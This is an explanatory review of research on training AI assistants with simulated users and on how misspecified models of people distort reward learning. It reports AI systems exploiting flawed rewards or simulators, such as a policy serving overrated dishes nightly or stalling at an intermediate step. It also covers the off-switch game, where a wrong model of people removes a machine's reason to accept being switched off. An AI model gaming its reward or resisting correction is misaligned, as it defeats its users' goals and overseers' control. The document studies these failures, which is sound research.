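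In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. This hardly affected the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent used its software tools about one fewer time on average. During training, the agent would earn the same reward with less practice at finding information. In a telecoms task, one simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

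A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly could still behave quite unlike a person. Under the brief, customers must wait for the agent's questions before giving details. A real customer who opens with their name, phone number and the full history of the fault would fail, while a simulator that waits its turn and thanks the agent in every message could pass. Jain and Sandhu did not compare their simulated customers with human ones, and their grader makes mistakes. Of the 54 conversations in which a separate mechanical check found that the simulated customer had skipped a required action, 23 had passed every criterion.

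A simulator told to act more like a real person can overdo it and become less realistic overall. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and get frustrated. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might help.

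### Can simulated labels replace human ones?

A model can choose the better of two outputs without talking like a person. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. But when it judged search results for relevance, it ranked search systems in nearly the same order as professional assessors did.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human and synthetic labels over a whole training run. The task was to teach a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk or run. At ten points in training, a labeller compared pairs of short movements and chose the better example of the task. The synthetic labeller always chose the movement that scored higher under the task's hand-written reward function. The human label was the majority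 choice of 50 people who judged each pair.

In the first round, human and synthetic labels agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Policies trained on the two kinds of labels still performed almost identically until the last round of labels. Before that round, the walking policy averaged 56% of the reference performance with human labels and 54% with synthetic ones, where the reference was a policy trained directly on the reward function. For running, where the labels disagreed most, the averages were 40% and 42%. Synthetic labels were therefore good enough to predict how a policy trained on human labels would perform before the last round.

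Human labels worked better at first. After one round, the walking policies reached 87% of the reference with human labels and 69% with synthetic ones. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this was because people could call a pair a tie, while the formula picked a winner even between two bodies flailing on the floor. After the last round, synthetic labels worked better, with 91% against 80% for human labels on walking and 96% against 61% on standing. The researchers think people found it harder to steer the policy once its movements were close to the target.

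The comparison favored the formula, however, because the formula also scored the final performances. The body that learned to "walk" from human labels actually runs, with both feet off the ground. The late gap may therefore come partly from people rewarding something the formula doesn't measure, as well as from their mistakes.

*TaP* (2025) compared human judgements with those of language models on 300 pairs of answers. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, and agreement between people and models was about as high, reaching 90.33% in the best case. On these pairs, a model's label predicted a person's choice about as well as another person's label would. But the models' labels matched each other more than 90% of the time, so the models probably share many of their mistakes, and labels from several models are a poor substitute for labels from several people.

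Simulated users match real people more closely when the choice is clear. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people checked 100 pairs that three language models had labelled. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label in 77.4% of cases when the models were unanimous and 57.9% when they split two to one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found a similar pattern with language models that labelled with human guidance. Its best method matched 93% of verified human labels on uncontroversial questions and 84% on subjective ones. People labelling the same pairs without help from a language model matched 81% and 76%, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about matters of taste.

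### The limits of short role-plays

Most participants in these comparisons were acting. The person returning the air purifier had never owned it, and would not get a refund by persisting or lose money by giving up. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played the part badly, and one criterion was whether they had made a reasonable effort to complete the task. This sensibly guards against careless participants, but it may also have removed people who gave up much as an annoyed customer would. If so, the real gap is larger than reported.

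*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) partly addresses this problem by asking participants to bring a product they already had in mind, so they didn't have to rely on a written description of what they were supposed to want. The study recruited 25 people for each shopping assistant it tested and built a matching simulated shopper for each product.

The comparisons also don't isolate response error. In τ-bench, the person and the simulator start with the same brief, but once their opening messages differ, the agent replies differently to each. The results therefore measure differences between whole conversations, including both response errors and their later effects.

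These studies show almost nothing about lasting changes in attitude. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes in total, and each task gave participants a new set of wants. Frustration with the first order could carry over to the second, but the study didn't track it. Wang and colleagues' participants averaged 14.5 conversations over two to three hours, but the researchers compared the conversations by topic, not by how people changed from the first to the last. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the agent again. To find out whether they actually would, and whether they would still check its work after three months, researchers would have to follow people with wants of their own for that long.

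## How well do systems trained with simulated people work with real people?

Developers can't tell from similarity scores whether simulated training works, because an inaccurate simulator can still lead to a good policy. They have to train the same assistant with different simulators and test each version with real people. Suh and colleagues did this in 2026, in what they describe as the first systematic study of how the choice of language-model simulator affects an assistant's work with real users.

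### The same assistant, trained with different simulators

The researchers made each assistant in the main comparison by training a copy of the same small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. Only the simulated user differed between training runs, and every simulated user was a version of one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Each simulated conversation had a goal, such as rewriting a text more concisely. A language model had extracted these goals from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. Only the simulated user was given the goal, so the assistant had to infer it from the user's messages. After at most five exchanges, two other language models used the conversation and the goal to score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Their average score was the reward.

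The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and training made it more likely to reply as it had in the higher-scoring ones. A full training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors.

The simplest role-playing simulator was prompted to act as a human user with a given goal, give little detail and make occasional mistakes. This is the most common design, and projects such as UserRL (2025) also use it. The fine-tuned simulator learned from about 269,000 English WildChat conversations to write the user's messages.

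For the human test, 283 people on Prolific worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read it, so they would have some idea of what they wanted. Each participant then talked with two of the three assistants at once for at least five turns, seeing their replies side by side without the assistants' names. The participant picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

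| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs. starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Ties count as half a win. At least 90 people made each comparison, which gave at least 450 choices per row.

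People did not reliably prefer the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the model it started from. The interval includes a small improvement, but a 50.6% win rate is a poor result for 100,000 conversations. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped only moderately, since people still preferred the starting model about two times in five.

From the training scores alone, a developer would have expected people to notice a large improvement. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for the starting model.

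This assistant did much worse than its rival when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the language-model judges still gave it 72.9, 12 points more than the starting model's 60.9. People did not see that improvement. The fine-tuned simulator may still be easier to please than a person, or the judges may reward things people don't care about. Participants often found this assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. The tests also covered different tasks, since the simulated conversations involved all kinds of requests and the human ones involved only writing.

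Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with several simulators as a practical substitute for human studies. Their results support using these tests to decide which of two assistants is better, but give much less reason to trust the size of any improvement the tests measure.

The better assistant might have learned to exploit the fine-tuned simulator it was trained with. To check, the researchers fine-tuned another simulator on WildChat conversations from a different period, mostly with newer OpenAI models. With this new simulator, the better assistant scored 82.8, almost the same as with the original one, while the assistant trained with simple role-play scored 73.0.

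### Where the improvement came from

Human studies are expensive, so the researchers used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat conversations, for their more detailed comparisons. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three language models that were not used in training check the reply against about 11 criteria written for that conversation.

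| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing simulator | 53.6% |
| Role-playing simulator, with a real person's first message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing simulator, with a real first message and varied personas | 57.7% |
| The same, with the larger Qwen3-32B playing the user | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% |
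| Fine-tuned simulator, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% |
| No simulator, single replies to real conversations | 61.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point.

The two assistants that people compared in the human study differed in how their training conversations began as well as in how the simulated users replied. Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator always opened with a message from a real person, while the simplest role-playing simulator wrote its own. On WildBench, real openings alone account for 3 of the 8 percentage points between the two assistants. They may also account for some of the 57.3% win rate in the human study, but we can't tell how much, because no participant used an assistant trained with both role-play and real openings.

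Personas such as "impatient" or "makes frequent typos" added about one point, which is within the margin of error. Even with both changes, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator lost 58.5% of direct comparisons on WildBench to the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

Using a more capable model did not make the role-playing simulator significantly more useful. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without sounding more human. Size did help the fine-tuned simulator, mainly in the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters, where the assistant trained with the larger simulator won 56.8% of comparisons. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted the wording of real users' messages more accurately. Developers with more computing power may therefore gain little from it unless they also have records of real people.

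The benefit depended heavily on the type of task. Compared with training on a simulator that simply role-plays a user, training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of criteria met by 12.9 points for creative writing, 11.8 for role-playing and 10.2 for editing. The difference was not significant for mathematics and coding. The researchers attribute this to the fact that these tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. This seems plausible, and it fits the finding that training with the fine-tuned simulator did not significantly improve numerical accuracy or the correctness of code. But these category results come from language-model judges, since the human study included no mathematics or coding tasks.

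The researchers trained the assistant in the last row of the table without a simulator. They took real conversations, had it write one reply at a time, and rewarded each reply separately. It beat all the assistants trained with 14-billion-parameter role-playing simulators and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator of that size, winning 49.3% of comparisons. So a developer who already has the real conversations needed to fine-tune a simulator might do about as well on WildBench without simulating anyone.

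WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a useful question early on. In whole conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored only slightly higher, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. People have not yet compared these two assistants.

### The earlier evidence from a cooking game

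Researchers had seen a similar problem years before in cooperative games. The best game-playing programs of the 2010s learned largely by playing copies of themselves and beat human experts without having practised against people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that this works because the games are competitive. If a chess program expects perfect play and its opponent blunders, the program benefits. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players. In the paper's example, an AI chooses a path that would earn the team 8 points if its partner made the best choice, but the partner chooses differently and the team gets 1.

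The researchers tested this with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other and some where neither cook could make a soup alone.

Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents. Another trained with a model of a human player, a neural network that had learned to copy people's moves from recorded games. Each kitchen had only 12 to 17 recordings, and the researchers used half of them for this model. They used the other half to make a second human model, which took the human player's place in simulated tests.

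The agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with the stand-in human. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent always used the top one. When its partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup that never came.

Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in the simulated tests. In some cases, the agent and a person did better together than two people did.

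Training with even a very crude model of people was therefore better than training with none. The model sometimes repeated the same move forever, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in the same place. They considered it a very poor imitation of a person in two of the kitchens, where the agent trained with it gained little.

Even a small error in the human model could badly disrupt a planning program. In the two kitchens where the researchers could run it, the program cooperated well when it had the exact model of its partner. When they gave it one of two models of a person and paired it with the other, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, even though both models came from recordings of the same kitchen. This happened partly because the researchers had made both players' moves completely predictable to keep the planning manageable, so nothing broke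 the loop.

Real people also did things that none of the models in the experiment accounted for. Many participants knew their partner was an AI and seemed more interested in testing it than in making soup, for instance by standing in its way. Carroll and colleagues removed uncooperative games from the main analysis. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Removing them makes sense for measuring cooperation, but people test deployed systems too.

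### Generating a wider range of partners

A single simulated person can represent only a small part of how people play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to cover more of it with a method called GAMMA. A neural network compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers, which can capture traits such as a player's skill, speed and preferred strategy. It learns to predict the player's moves from those numbers and the game so far. The researchers can then create a partner who isn't in any recording by choosing new numbers. The agent being trained gets a new partner in every game, so it has to learn to cooperate with all of them.

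The recordings can come from people or from populations of artificial players. Liang and colleagues produced artificial populations with three existing methods, FCP, CoMeDi and MEP. They also combined the MEP population with a small number of human recordings, training the network further on the human games and choosing new partners whose numbers were close to the human average.

They then recruited 80 people to play 60-second games with the agents in two difficult kitchens. One was Counter Circuit from the 2019 study. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, was a new version with both onion and tomato soup, where one wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. Each cell in the table gives the average team score for agents trained with the original partners, then for agents trained with generated ones.

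| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 → 57.9 | 34.4 → 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 → 72.2 | 27.1 → 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 → 81.1 (not significant) | 64.0 → 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 → 59.7 | 85.3 → 77.5 (not significant) |
| MEP population and human recordings | 91.1 (generated only) | 93.1 (generated only) |

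Generated partners helped in most cases, and more than doubled the score for FCP in Counter Circuit, but they could not make up for a strategy that was missing from the data. The CoMeDi population never made tomato soup in the new kitchen, so its generated partners didn't either, and the resulting agent did poorly with people who wanted tomatoes.

In Liang and colleagues' more complicated kitchen, an agent trained with a simple human model, based on a few dozen short recordings, scored 85.3 with real people (the row for human recordings). This was well above all three agents trained directly with artificial populations, whereas earlier work had found that agents trained only with artificial players could outperform those trained with a copied human. The combined method scored 93.1, which was not significantly higher than 85.3.

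In Counter Circuit, by contrast, the combined method scored much higher than training with one copied human, at 91.1 to 53.5. A simulated test would have missed this advantage, because when a model of a human player took the person's place, the combined method learned faster but its final score was no better. Liang and colleagues explain that an agent trained with one copied human learns to exploit that kind of model, which raises its score with similar models but makes it less adaptable to people. The chat experiment had the same problem, since the highest training scores were a poor guide to what people would prefer.

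### AssistanceZero with real builders

The Minecraft assistant from *AssistanceZero* is a more encouraging case. *AssistanceZero* first tested different training algorithms with the same simulated builder, which had learned to imitate people. Working alone, this builder completed 70.8% of a house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. The builder and the AssistanceZero assistant together completed 79.8%, and the builder placed or broke only 158 blocks.

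With the same builder, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO did much worse. Assistants trained with its basic version contributed nothing to the house, and the best of several improved versions contributed 7.2%, compared with 27.0% for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues think this happened because the assistant starts without the plan, so most blocks it places are wrong and lose points, and it learns to build almost nothing before it has learned to predict what the person wants. AssistanceZero learns to predict the builder's actions and the reward separately, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. So when an assistant performs poorly, the cause may be the training algorithm rather than the simulator.

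The developers also found that, in Minecraft, the most useful simulated builders combined imitation of real players with planning. Earlier assistance games had often used builders that only planned or learned how to get a high score, and real people may not behave that way.

Real people needed significantly fewer actions to build houses with the assistant than alone. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by a method similar to the usual pretraining and fine-tuning of chatbots, and nearly as helpful as an expert human partner. It also responded sensibly to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and it removed the others.

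This is good evidence that training with simulated people can produce a system that helps real ones, but weaker evidence about why. The human study compared ways of training an assistant. It didn't change only the simulator, as Suh and colleagues did, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having a realistic builder. Minecraft also gives the assistant an unusually clear view of what the person is doing, because every block is a clue to the plan, and there are fewer clues in something like a half-written personal statement.

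### Response error or attitude change?

The failures in these experiments look mostly like response error, because the researchers improved the results without modelling any change in what people wanted. In the chat study, both kinds of simulator kept the user's goal fixed, and neither could represent a person losing trust over many conversations. Training still improved when the researchers replaced invented openings and replies with more realistic ones. In Overcooked, the copied humans also followed a fixed rule, but they made better training partners than copies of the agent.

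People's preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tended to grow over the conversation. The same thing happened when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, so compounding response errors are enough to explain the trend, though people could also have become increasingly annoyed with the alternative.

The human studies also gave attitudes little chance to change. A typical session in the chat experiment took about 20 minutes, including practice. The two assistants had no names and swapped sides at random on every turn. This made the comparison of replies fair, but it meant that participants could hardly come to trust or resent either assistant in particular. Each turn also continued from whichever reply the person preferred, so an assistant never had to continue a conversation from a reply the person had rejected.

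People in the 2019 cooking-game study did change in one way, by learning their AI partner's habits as they played. Some agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with a person standing in the way, and players learned to move. This new belief about the AI is also an attitude change, and it made the team more successful. Carroll and colleagues suspect that it is one reason these agents did better with real people than simulations had predicted. Their human model couldn't learn in this way, so an agent trained with it couldn't learn that people would adapt.

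Participants in the 2024 study also scored higher as they played more games. Much of this improvement probably came from learning the game itself, since they met different agents in random order and about half described themselves as Overcooked novices.

People's adaptation can also hide how unhelpful an agent is. Liang and colleagues point out that a person can make up for a bad partner by doing the work alone, so they asked players to rate the agents as well as recording the scores. Some players described the weaker agents as frustrating or said they got in the way. People will usually carry on anyway in a 60-second game for a research study, but at home they could turn the agent off.

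## How accurate must a model of people be if people do not change?

Even if people do not change, the assumed model of their behaviour can be wrong, an error called *misspecification*. In experiments so far, a crude model was sometimes good enough and sometimes useless, and theory explains part of the difference. Much of that theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI infers what someone wants from their choices.

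### Misreading a short-sighted parent

The usual model makes better options exponentially more likely. Write r(c) for how good option c is by the person's standard, and β for how consistently they choose:

P(person chooses c) = e^(β × r(c)) / sum over all available options c′ of e^(β × r(c′))

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, the model is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Researchers call such a person "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational". An AI that assumes this model looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

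A parent has a free hour each evening. They can watch television, which is worth 1 point immediately, or cook a stew that the family will eat two days later, when it will be worth 3 points. On reflection, the parent takes 10% off the value for each day of waiting, so the stew is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 points now, more than the television. But in the evening, the parent acts as if each day of waiting halves the value, so the stew counts for only 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 points. With β = 1, the parent cooks on 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 0.75)), or about 44%, of evenings.

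The dinner assistant has the right value for television but must infer the value of the stew, θ. It assumes the parent takes off 10% a day. To account for the 44%, it needs 0.81 × θ = 0.75, or θ ≈ 0.93. That is less than a third of the true value, so the assistant stops suggesting stew.

A short-sighted parent who values the stew at 3 and a patient one who values it at 0.93 make exactly the same choices. Observing ten more years of evenings would only make the estimate of the 44% more precise. Checking the model against the data wouldn't distinguish the two parents either, because the model fits perfectly.

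### A tiny error that ruins the inference

In this example, the model was badly wrong about the parent's patience. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines when a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. It measures the error in the human model by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

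The paper's first main theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recorded choices, and any tolerance above zero. In every such case, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and for every possible reward. Yet the squared error in this person's inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

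To construct this person, Hong and colleagues start with the assumed model and choose a true reward far from the one the AI will infer. They change the person's behaviour only under that true reward, raising the probability density in a tiny interval around each recorded choice to the highest level found anywhere in the model. The density now peaks at the recorded choices, so an AI with the right model of this person would infer the true reward, but an AI with the assumed model infers the wrong one. Narrowing the intervals brings the KL divergence as close to 0 as we like without changing either inference.

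The example involves a single choice between 0 and 1, which we can think of as how much chilli someone puts in their dinner. People with θ near 0 like mild food, and people with θ near 1 like it hot. Someone might like mild food but, unusually, also like the maximum amount of chilli. If the assistant's only record is from an evening when they used all the chilli, it will infer that they like hot food.

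This person is possible but contrived, since someone who likes 0.73 of a spoonful of chilli presumably also likes 0.74. Their quirks also have to fall exactly on the recorded choices, even though the intervals are so narrow that the person would rarely choose anything inside them.

### When a better model does help

Hong and colleagues' second main theorem excludes such people by assumption. It also averages over all the datasets a person might produce, so an unlucky one can't decide the result:

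expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers only the situations the person gets into, given what they really want. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If the logarithm of any one action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as c requires. As θ rises, an action may therefore become more likely and then less likely, but it can't become more likely again. The proof needs strong log-concavity to hold for both the real person and the assumed model.

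If the average divergence halves, the limit on the squared error halves too. The limit on the distance shrinks more slowly, and halving it requires reducing the average divergence to a quarter of its original value. A lower limit doesn't mean that every improvement to the model will improve the inferred reward.

Sensible people can break the assumption. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation example, and the same can happen with shopping. Suppose a market has a fishmonger and a butcher, and the parent has time for only one of them. Fish is worth θ, meat is worth 10 − θ, and a greengrocer across town is worth 6. The parent goes to the market for meat if θ is below 4, to the greengrocer if θ is between 4 and 6, and to the market for fish if θ is above 6. So as θ rises, the parent becomes less likely to go to the market, then more likely again.

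For short-sighted people, the researchers also limit the divergence itself. The discount factor γ is the share of value that remains after each step of waiting, with γ̃ for the assumed person and γ* for the real one:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

This limit can be far too high to be useful. The grid experiments in the same paper have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a correct discount factor of 0.98. If a person's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of 500. The AI considered only values from 1 to 4 for the goal, so its squared error could not exceed 9. The guarantee would therefore add nothing unless c were above about 111.

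The errors in the experiments were less severe than this limit suggests. A simulated person moved around a grid, with a 30% chance of slipping in a direction they hadn't chosen. They could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3. Short-sighted people favored the waypoint too much, and people who underestimated the slipping favored the goal too much. In all three grids, small divergences between the AI's model and the simulated person led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The same pattern held in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the AI had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

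Ten real people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human. They made a series of increasingly accurate models by mixing more and more of the imitator's moves into those of a near-perfect player. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model did.

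This result is encouraging, but the test improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which is an unusually reliable method. A developer who corrects one bias in a model may make the model less accurate, because that bias may have been offsetting another. The test also involved inferring only one number, and a family's dinner preferences take more than one number to describe.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how a person can depart from each standard model without causing faulty inferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, characterise the departures that keep the error below a chosen threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' first theorem. The disagreement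 is over how much the bad cases matter in practice, which a study of ten people playing one game can't settle.

### What a developer can check

A developer can check whether her own model is log-concave, because she has its formula. She can calculate the probability of each action as θ varies and see whether its logarithm always bends downwards. She can also check whether several rewards fit her data equally well under that model, since the theorem assumes that only one fits best.

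She can't check log-concavity for the real person, because she would need to know how that same person would behave under every possible set of preferences.

The divergence between the model and real people is easier to measure in a laboratory than at home. In a laboratory, a researcher can tell people what to aim for, as in the game Lunar Lander, and compare their moves with the model's predictions for that goal. At home, nobody tells a parent how much to value stew, so a good fit to the parent's evening choices is only weak evidence that the model is accurate. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward without realising it.

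### From an accurate reward model to a bad policy

A nearly correct reward model can still produce a bad policy. Hong and colleagues don't try to bound how badly a policy trained on the inferred reward might perform, because in some environments small errors in reward lead to large differences in outcome. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which co-author Lukas (2025) summarises in a blog post, examines when low error does ensure low regret.

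Suppose people rate dinner plans from 0 to 10, and one plan in 10,000 uses wild mushrooms that the children picked in the woods. These plans should get 0, but the reward model gives them 11. If it gets everything else right, its average error is about 0.001 points, which most developers would be very happy with. But a policy trained on this reward model serves wild mushrooms every night, because those plans get the highest score.

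The general result uses two thresholds. The first, ε, is the average error that the developer accepts, as a share of the range of true rewards. The second, L, is the regret the developer wants to stay below, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and everything it ever does makes up less than a share ε of the training data. Then some reward model with an average error of at most ε makes this policy look best. The reward model can overrate that small part of the data by more than the whole range of true rewards and still keep its average error within ε.

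If the data has complete coverage, meaning that every action in every situation has some chance of appearing, a small enough average error ε guarantees regret below L. But even in the most favourable case, the guarantee requires ε to be less than L/√2 times the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. This condition is provably within a factor of √2 of the best possible. If the rarest combination has a probability of one in a million and the developer wants regret below 0.1, ε must be below about 7 parts in 100 million.

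No dataset is safe if there are enough ways for a policy to go wrong. Suppose ε is 1%, and there are 100 bad policies that never do the same thing in the same situation. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them has a share of 1% or less. Lukas suggests that chatbots may be in this position, because they can give the same harmful answer in so many styles. One of his examples is an answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji, which the people who label the training data will hardly ever see.

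A penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in RLHF, doesn't restore the guarantee. Training with the penalty can provably still fail if, for every prompt, the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. Language models probably meet this condition, since they give almost all possible answers a very low probability.

These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model could pass the developer's test, but not how often training produces one. Lukas calls them weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. For training without a penalty, the researchers found an exact test of whether a dataset is safe, but it requires the true reward, which is what the developer is trying to learn. The developer can at least check whether her trained policy often does things that were rare in the data, a check that the assistant with three reminders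 a day would fail.

### Options, beliefs and means

A model of a person can be misspecified because it is wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, without noticing the dull packet next to it, which is cheaper and has more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error is in the denominator of the choice formula, where the sum includes a packet the shopper never considered.

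Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with patches of lava, and gave the robot various wrong lists of the routes the person could have shown it. They measured how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the right list. The median loss was 0 for every kind of mistake, so a wrong list often did no harm. When the robot's list contained all the person's options plus a better one, as in the peanut example, the average loss was 0.23.

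When each list also had options missing from the other, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The best route the person could show was sometimes the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. The researchers therefore suggest listing too many options rather than too few. This wouldn't help the peanut buyer, but it makes a complete reversal less likely because a long list usually includes something worse than what the person chose. But they drew the lists at random, and real people overlook options more systematically.

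People's judgements also depend on what they think the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives very well may prefer the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to drive badly, learning from that preference could cause it to drive off the cliff.

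In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that never moved at random scored 7.9 when the simulated labeller knew this and 3.5 when the labeller thought half its moves would be random. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the labeller knew this and −8.5 when the labeller thought it never would. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored higher when the labeller wrongly assumed it never would (3.1) than when the labeller knew the true rate (1.5).

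The researchers also showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. All three groups then compared fast and cautious clips of legal driving. Among the 138 people in the analysis, those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

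A model of people must also account for their beliefs about the environment. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 people in which instructions changed how participants thought a grid world worked. This changed their feedback, whether they were comparing routes, correcting them or using an off switch. A learning method that ignores these beliefs would mistake the altered feedback for a change in what people want.

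An AI can also mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

The main example has an ordinary state worth 0 points, an intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large number of points. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the ordinary state and usually stays there a long time. Suppose it stays for 100 moves on average and the goal is worth 100 points. Going round the loop then earns 99 points in 102 moves, or about 0.97 per move. Now suppose the reward model gives the intermediate step 5 points instead of −1, because people are pleased to see progress. Staying at that step forever scores 5 per move, while going round the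 loop scores only about 1.03. The trained system therefore never reaches the goal, and by the true standard it earns −1 per move, the worst possible result.

This mistake can come from how people compare short clips. A person may prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method assumes that they count only what happened during the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if the clips are only one move long, the learned reward can reproduce the person's expectations about the future instead of what is good in itself. They point to an agent in an earlier study of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed on the top rung once it got there. They expect this problem wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat, but their theorem about slight confusion covers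 only the three-state example.

### The off-switch game

A wrong model of people can also remove an AI's reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine with a plan whose value to a person, U, is uncertain. The machine can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

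Suppose the plan has a 75% chance of being worth 4 and a 25% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average. If the machine waits, the result depends on which plans the person allows:

value of waiting = 3 × (share of good plans allowed) − 2 × (share of bad plans allowed)

| Good plans allowed | Bad plans allowed | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
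| 100% | 0% | 3.0 | Wait |
| 90% | 10% | 2.5 | Wait |
| 60% | 40% | 1.0 | Wait or act |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | Act |

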